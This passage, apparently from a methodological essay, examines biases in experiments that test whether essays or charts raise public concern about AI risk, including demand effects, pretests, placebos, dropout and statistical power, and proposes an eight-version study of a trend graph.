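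In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, knowing the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. They then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, the offer increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. The offer made no detectable difference among people recruited through a survey company.

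Part of the reason may be that participants did not know how to help the researchers. Only 33 per cent of those who received no hint could pick the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and many people failed even though they had read it a few minutes earlier. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raises the possibility that demand effects look small because online respondents hardly notice what they read. People who volunteer to read a long essay are probably more attentive. They can also guess the purpose of the test more easily, since a question about the danger of AI follows an essay warning about it.

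Even a small demand effect matters when an essay's own effect is small, and the average rise in Scott Alexander's 2016 essay test was 0.5 points. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, on cautious assumptions, people who guess the purpose could inflate an effect by two to three percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 10, three per cent of the range is 0.27 points. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. Their bounds on the resulting bias averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they considered modest. That comes to 0.33 points if answers about AI risk have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as this section assumes throughout.

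A demand effect that is equally large in every group cancels out when researchers compare the groups. To measure how much people change their answers to match what researchers expect, researchers can tell one randomly chosen group that they expect concern to rise and another that they expect it to fall. If the two groups' answers differ widely, a half-point rise in concern could be partly or wholly a demand effect.

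### Anchoring on a pretest

People who answer a question before reading may remember their answer and stay close to it to appear consistent. This would make an essay look less persuasive than it is. A pretest could also make the essay look more persuasive than it is, by drawing attention to the opinion the researcher wants to change.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies and found similar effects. But in a larger comparison, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) gave six experiments to 13,163 Americans and found that asking people twice reduced the measured effect by about 20 per cent (95 per cent interval: 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). A true rise of 0.5 points would therefore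 appear as about 0.4.

Putting other questions between the two measurements did not help. Most people seem to remember their first answer poorly anyway. Among those whose answers changed, only 39 per cent described the change correctly, and half thought their opinion had stayed the same. The reduction was much larger among people who accurately reported whether and how their answers had changed, so a pretest might have a stronger effect on attentive essay readers. Jordan and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive, because reading the experimental text also affected who reported accurately.

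They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because a person's first answer explains much of the variation in the second. In their experiments that gave different texts to different groups, a pretest typically cut the standard error, a measure of the random error in an estimate, by about 41 per cent. Even if the pretest shrinks the effect by 20 per cent, the effect is 0.8/0.59 ≈ 1.36 times as large relative to the standard error as it would be without one. Getting the same improvement without a pretest would take 84 per cent more people.

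*Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out, however, that the expected gain in precision depends on the design not reducing the sample. A long questionnaire before a 20,000-word essay could easily make people drop out.

Alexander gave only half of his participants a pretest, but a commenter called suntzuanime objected that this could not control for politeness. Readers may be more willing to endorse a claim simply because someone has just argued for it, whether or not they took the pretest.

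### Placebo essays that readers recognise

A placebo essay controls for politeness only if its readers feel as much pressure to change their answers as readers of the real essays do. Someone who recognises the placebo has no reason to report more concern. The placebo group's answers then change too little, and the real essays look more persuasive than they are.

Some of Alexander's participants immediately recognised the placebo, an essay about simulated universes. He hoped that people would forget which essay they had read if he surveyed them again after a year, but jefftk, who read the placebo, expected to remember. Recognising the placebo may also bias answers on the first day, when people decide whether to change them.

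A better placebo would be a persuasive essay that matches the real one in length and style. An essay with charts arguing that AI will transform translation would be harder to recognise as a placebo than one about simulated universes. But a placebo closer to the subject is also more likely to change readers' opinions of AI risk. Researchers could use two placebos, one about AI and one about something else, and check whether their readers give different answers. They could also ask all participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

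Testing a graph mostly avoids the problem, because the comparison group reads the same warning without the graph and no participant needs to know that another version exists.

### Volunteers and prior familiarity

Random assignment makes groups comparable with each other, but the participants may still differ from the public. Alexander recruited readers of his own blog, whose familiarity with AI risk correlated with their concern about it at 0.47. Those who already knew the arguments therefore tended to start closer to the top of the scale.

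Such a sample probably understates the effect on a less informed audience. If newcomers elsewhere also rose by 0.8 points and everyone else by 0.3, an audience made up of nine newcomers for every informed reader would rise by 0.75 points instead of 0.5:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

But blog readers who are new to the argument may trust Alexander and enjoy long arguments, so people who don't read his blog might change their views much less. Prior knowledge of the argument shrinks the measured effect, and Alexander's data cannot show whether this outweighs the increase from readers liking him.

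Recruiting people through a general survey, without naming the subject in the invitation, reduces both errors. Some panels also invite people at random instead of accepting anyone who signs up. The typical member of the random panel that Jordan and colleagues used had taken two surveys in the past month, compared with at least 30 for the typical worker on the paid site Prolific. Researchers should also ask about familiarity before people read the essay.

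### Dropout before the follow-up

By a commenter's count, 35 per cent of the 3,627 people in Alexander's first survey did not return a month later. Dropout can bias a result in either direction, depending on who leaves.

One reader, Danielfrank, suspected that people who found the idea of AI risk nauseating had avoided the second survey. TheWorst replied that people can find a subject unpleasant because they take it seriously, as with cancer. Many people may have skipped the second survey for more ordinary reasons. Adam, who took only the first, does not read the blog regularly and missed the second.

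Suppose the readers who left had been one point less concerned, on average, than those who returned. Comparing everyone who took the first survey with everyone who took the second would then show a 0.35-point rise in average concern, even if nobody had changed their mind. That is more than the 0.3 points of the original rise that remained after a month. Comparing returning readers' answers with their own earlier ones removes this error but gives no information about the people who left.

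Comparisons between essays are safer if each essay loses the same kinds of people. If one essay drove away sceptics and another did not, the first would seem to have a more lasting effect. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but do not prove that the same kinds of people left. If a researcher assumes nothing about the missing 35 per cent, their answers could all be 1 or all be 10, so the average for everyone could lie anywhere in a range 3.2 points wide. Statistical adjustments can narrow that range only with further assumptions, so it is better to pay people to return and to send reminders.

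Some people also don't finish the essay. Alexander told participants to stop reading if theirs bored them, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive. For the same reason, researchers should keep these people in the analysis. Removing them would leave each essay with the readers who liked it most.

### Scales with undefined points

On a scale from 1 to 10, a 6 can mean mild unease to one person and alarm to another. If each person interprets the scale the same way before and after reading, random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, so they only add noise. The error is more serious when the essay changes what the numbers or words mean to readers.

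One participant, PGD, struggled with the questions because the survey's terms did not fit his idea of intelligence. He could not regard a machine that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips as intelligent. Another commenter explained that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve arbitrary problems quickly and efficiently. A reader who learns this definition from an essay may then give a higher score when asked whether AI will become superintelligent, because the new definition is less demanding, even though the reader expects the same machines as before.

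Readers can also change what they mean by a number on a rating scale. After reading a vivid description of human extinction, a person may reserve 10 for people who have quit their jobs to prevent it, and lower their own rating from 7 to 6 despite feeling more worried than before. The essay then looks less persuasive than it was.

Averaging the answers also treats every step on the scale as equally large. An essay that moves many people from 1 to 2 gets the same score as one that moves the same number from 9 to 10, though only the first has interested any unconcerned readers. Researchers can reduce these problems by describing each point in words, such as "I think about it but it does not worry me", and by defining terms like "human-level AI" on the survey page for every group. They should also publish the full distribution of answers.

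### Unstable answers about small probabilities

Asking for a probability gives the numbers a fixed meaning, but the AI Impacts polls suggested that many people have no settled estimate to report. Someone might answer 1 per cent on Monday and 5 per cent on Tuesday without having learned anything.

A few such changes can dominate an average. If ten people out of a thousand go from 1 to 50 per cent and nobody else moves, the average p(doom) rises by about half a percentage point, the same as if all thousand go from 1 to 1.5 per cent. A handful of careless answers could produce the first result, while the second would be a small but widespread change of opinion. It helps to report the median as well as the average, because the median would not change in the first case and would rise to 1.5 per cent in the second.

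Unstable answers can also make an essay seem to persuade sceptics. Suppose that everyone in a group really believes the risk is 10 per cent, but each time they are asked, a random one in ten answers 1 per cent. If a researcher looks only at those who first said 1 per cent, nine-tenths of them will say 10 per cent the next time. Their average rises from 1 to 9.1 per cent even if they read no essay, while the average for the whole group stays the same. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could make almost any text seem to work best on people who began with low estimates.

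Researchers can correct this error by comparing low scorers who read the essay with low scorers who read the placebo. The placebo readers' answers before and after reading also show how much people's answers change at random. Most lay readers will not reliably distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent, so researchers could put equivalents such as "1 in 1,000" next to the percentages.

### Salience mistaken for persuasion

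An essay may raise concern only by bringing AI risk to mind, as one of Alexander's readers suspected. If so, researchers who ask about concern immediately afterwards will overestimate how persuasive the arguments are. Similarly, a person who has just read about burglaries may say they are more worried about burglary, although they have learned nothing new about how common it is.

Testing readers again after a delay helps, because the effect of a reminder should fade. About two-thirds of the rise in Alexander's test remained after a month, which is some evidence that the essays did more than remind people of the subject. But a reminder can have lasting effects if it leads people to read more. After Alexander published the results, a reader called vpaul decided to read another of the essays and expected it might change their answers in a future survey. If an essay makes people curious and they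 find better arguments elsewhere, it has affected their opinion, but not through its own reasoning.

A more direct test would give one group a text of equal length that describes the debate about AI risk without arguing for either side. Comparing this group with readers of the persuasive essay would show what the arguments added. In a test of a graph, every version mentions the danger, so most of the effect of salience cancels out, though a striking chart may still hold attention longer than a table.

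### The smallest difference a test can detect

A test can avoid all these errors and still miss a real difference because it has too few readers. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The true difference must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

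smallest detectable difference ≈ σ√(15.7/n)

With 725 readers per essay, as in Alexander's test if the groups were equal, the smallest true difference between two essays that a test would detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.37 points if the standard deviation is 2.5 points. An observed difference would need to be about a quarter of a point to be significant, and a true difference of that size would be detected only half the time.

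The next table also shows how much a pretest helps, using Jordan and colleagues' figures for how much random error falls and the effect shrinks.

| Readers per version | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | In points (σ = 2.5) | In points, with a pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 725 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
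| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Alexander found no significant difference between his four AI essays. Four essays make six pairs, and a researcher who tests all six should use a stricter significance threshold for each. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by six, which raises the smallest detectable difference to 0.46 points. A difference of that size between the best and worst essays would be almost as large as the whole reported rise of 0.5 points, and there would still have been a one-in-five chance of not detecting it.

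The same limit applies to Alexander's check on the pretest. He saw no difference between the people who took it and those who did not, but with about 1,800 people in each half, he could reliably detect only a difference of 0.23 points or more. He could therefore have missed a 20 per cent reduction in a half-point rise, which is a difference of 0.1 points.

### An experiment that would isolate the graph

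To isolate the effect of a trend graph, researchers could write eight versions of a text about AI risk that differ only in how they present the trend. Each version would explain METR's time horizon, extend the trend, and argue that people may be unable to control the resulting systems and could suffer severe harm.

| Presentation | Trend continues | Trend levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | Version 1 | Version 2 |
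| Words and a table | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| Words and a linear chart | Version 5 | Version 6 |
| Words and a logarithmic chart | Version 7 | Version 8 |

Every version would include a sentence stating the latest and projected horizons. The table and both charts would show the same models, dates and values, so that the charts gave readers no more data than the table. The measured points would be identical in all eight versions, but the projection would keep doubling in half of them and flatten into an S-curve in the other half. Forecasters have published both kinds of projection, so the researchers would not have to invent data. They should label each projection as one possible forecast and, at the end, show all readers the one they had not seen.

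A ninth group would read a placebo text about AI that does not mention its dangers. The researchers could then compare the graph's added effect with the effect of the whole text.

The participants should be new to the argument. Researchers could survey people on how much they know about several subjects, including AI risk, and select those who know little about AI risk. At the very end of the study, they could show participants METR's graph and ask whether they had seen it before taking part. To hide the purpose of the pretest too, they could ask about pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

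After reading, participants would answer one question on each outcome before any others:

- **Speed:** in what year will AI be able to complete a month-long software project half the time? ("Never" would be an option.)
- **Risk:** what is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control by 2100?
- **Concern:** how worried are you about this? (Each point on the scale would have a description.)
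- **Support for action:** would you support a specific law, and would you give part of your payment for the survey to a group campaigning for it?

The comprehension questions would come after the opinion questions, because working through the trend could influence participants' opinions. Participants would read off the horizon on a given date, say how long it takes to double and estimate its value two doublings later. They would also say whether a five-hour horizon means that AI can run alone for five hours, which is a common misreading. A month later, the researchers would ask all the questions again without showing the text.

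To detect a difference of 0.25 points of concern (0.1 standard deviations) between two versions of an essay, researchers need 1,570 people per version, or about 850 with a pretest. Testing whether a chart has a different effect when the trend levels off requires twice as many people per group, because it compares two differences. With nine groups of about 1,700, the study would need 15,300 people in all. If a third drop out before the follow-up, it would have to start with about 23,000. If a chart adds only 0.1 points to concern, comparing just two versions would take more than 5,000 people per version.

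### What each result would mean

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The table and both charts change opinion equally, and more than words alone | The data matter, but drawing them does not |
| Both charts improve comprehension and change expected dates more than the table does | The picture conveys the trend better |
| The linear chart causes more concern than the logarithmic one, with equal comprehension | Readers respond to how steep the curve looks |
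| Charts raise concern even when the trend levels off | Charts lend the warning authority or attract attention to it |
| Charts bring expected dates forward but leave p(doom) and concern unchanged | Readers accept the trend but not the argument about control and harm |
| Charts raise concern but not support for action | Readers are more worried but do not favour the proposed law |
| Charts have an effect at first but not after a month | The chart had a temporary effect, perhaps by making the danger salient |

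Several of these results could occur together. A linear chart might raise concern both because it looks steep and because readers understand it better than a logarithmic one. If readers did understand one chart better than the other, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with linear charts of different heights.

A chart could also reduce concern. Readers would be using the information sensibly if this happened only when the trend levelled off. If concern fell when the trend continued, they might have expected even faster growth, which their pretest answers about dates would show. If those answers don't show this, readers may have distrusted the chart, and asking whether they believed the projection would help to confirm that.

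If all eight versions produced the same answers, a study with 1,700 people per version and a pretest would rule out a true effect on concern larger than about 0.12 points in either direction. The result would apply to one graph in one text, so a graph might still affect readers of an essay that does not state the trend in words.
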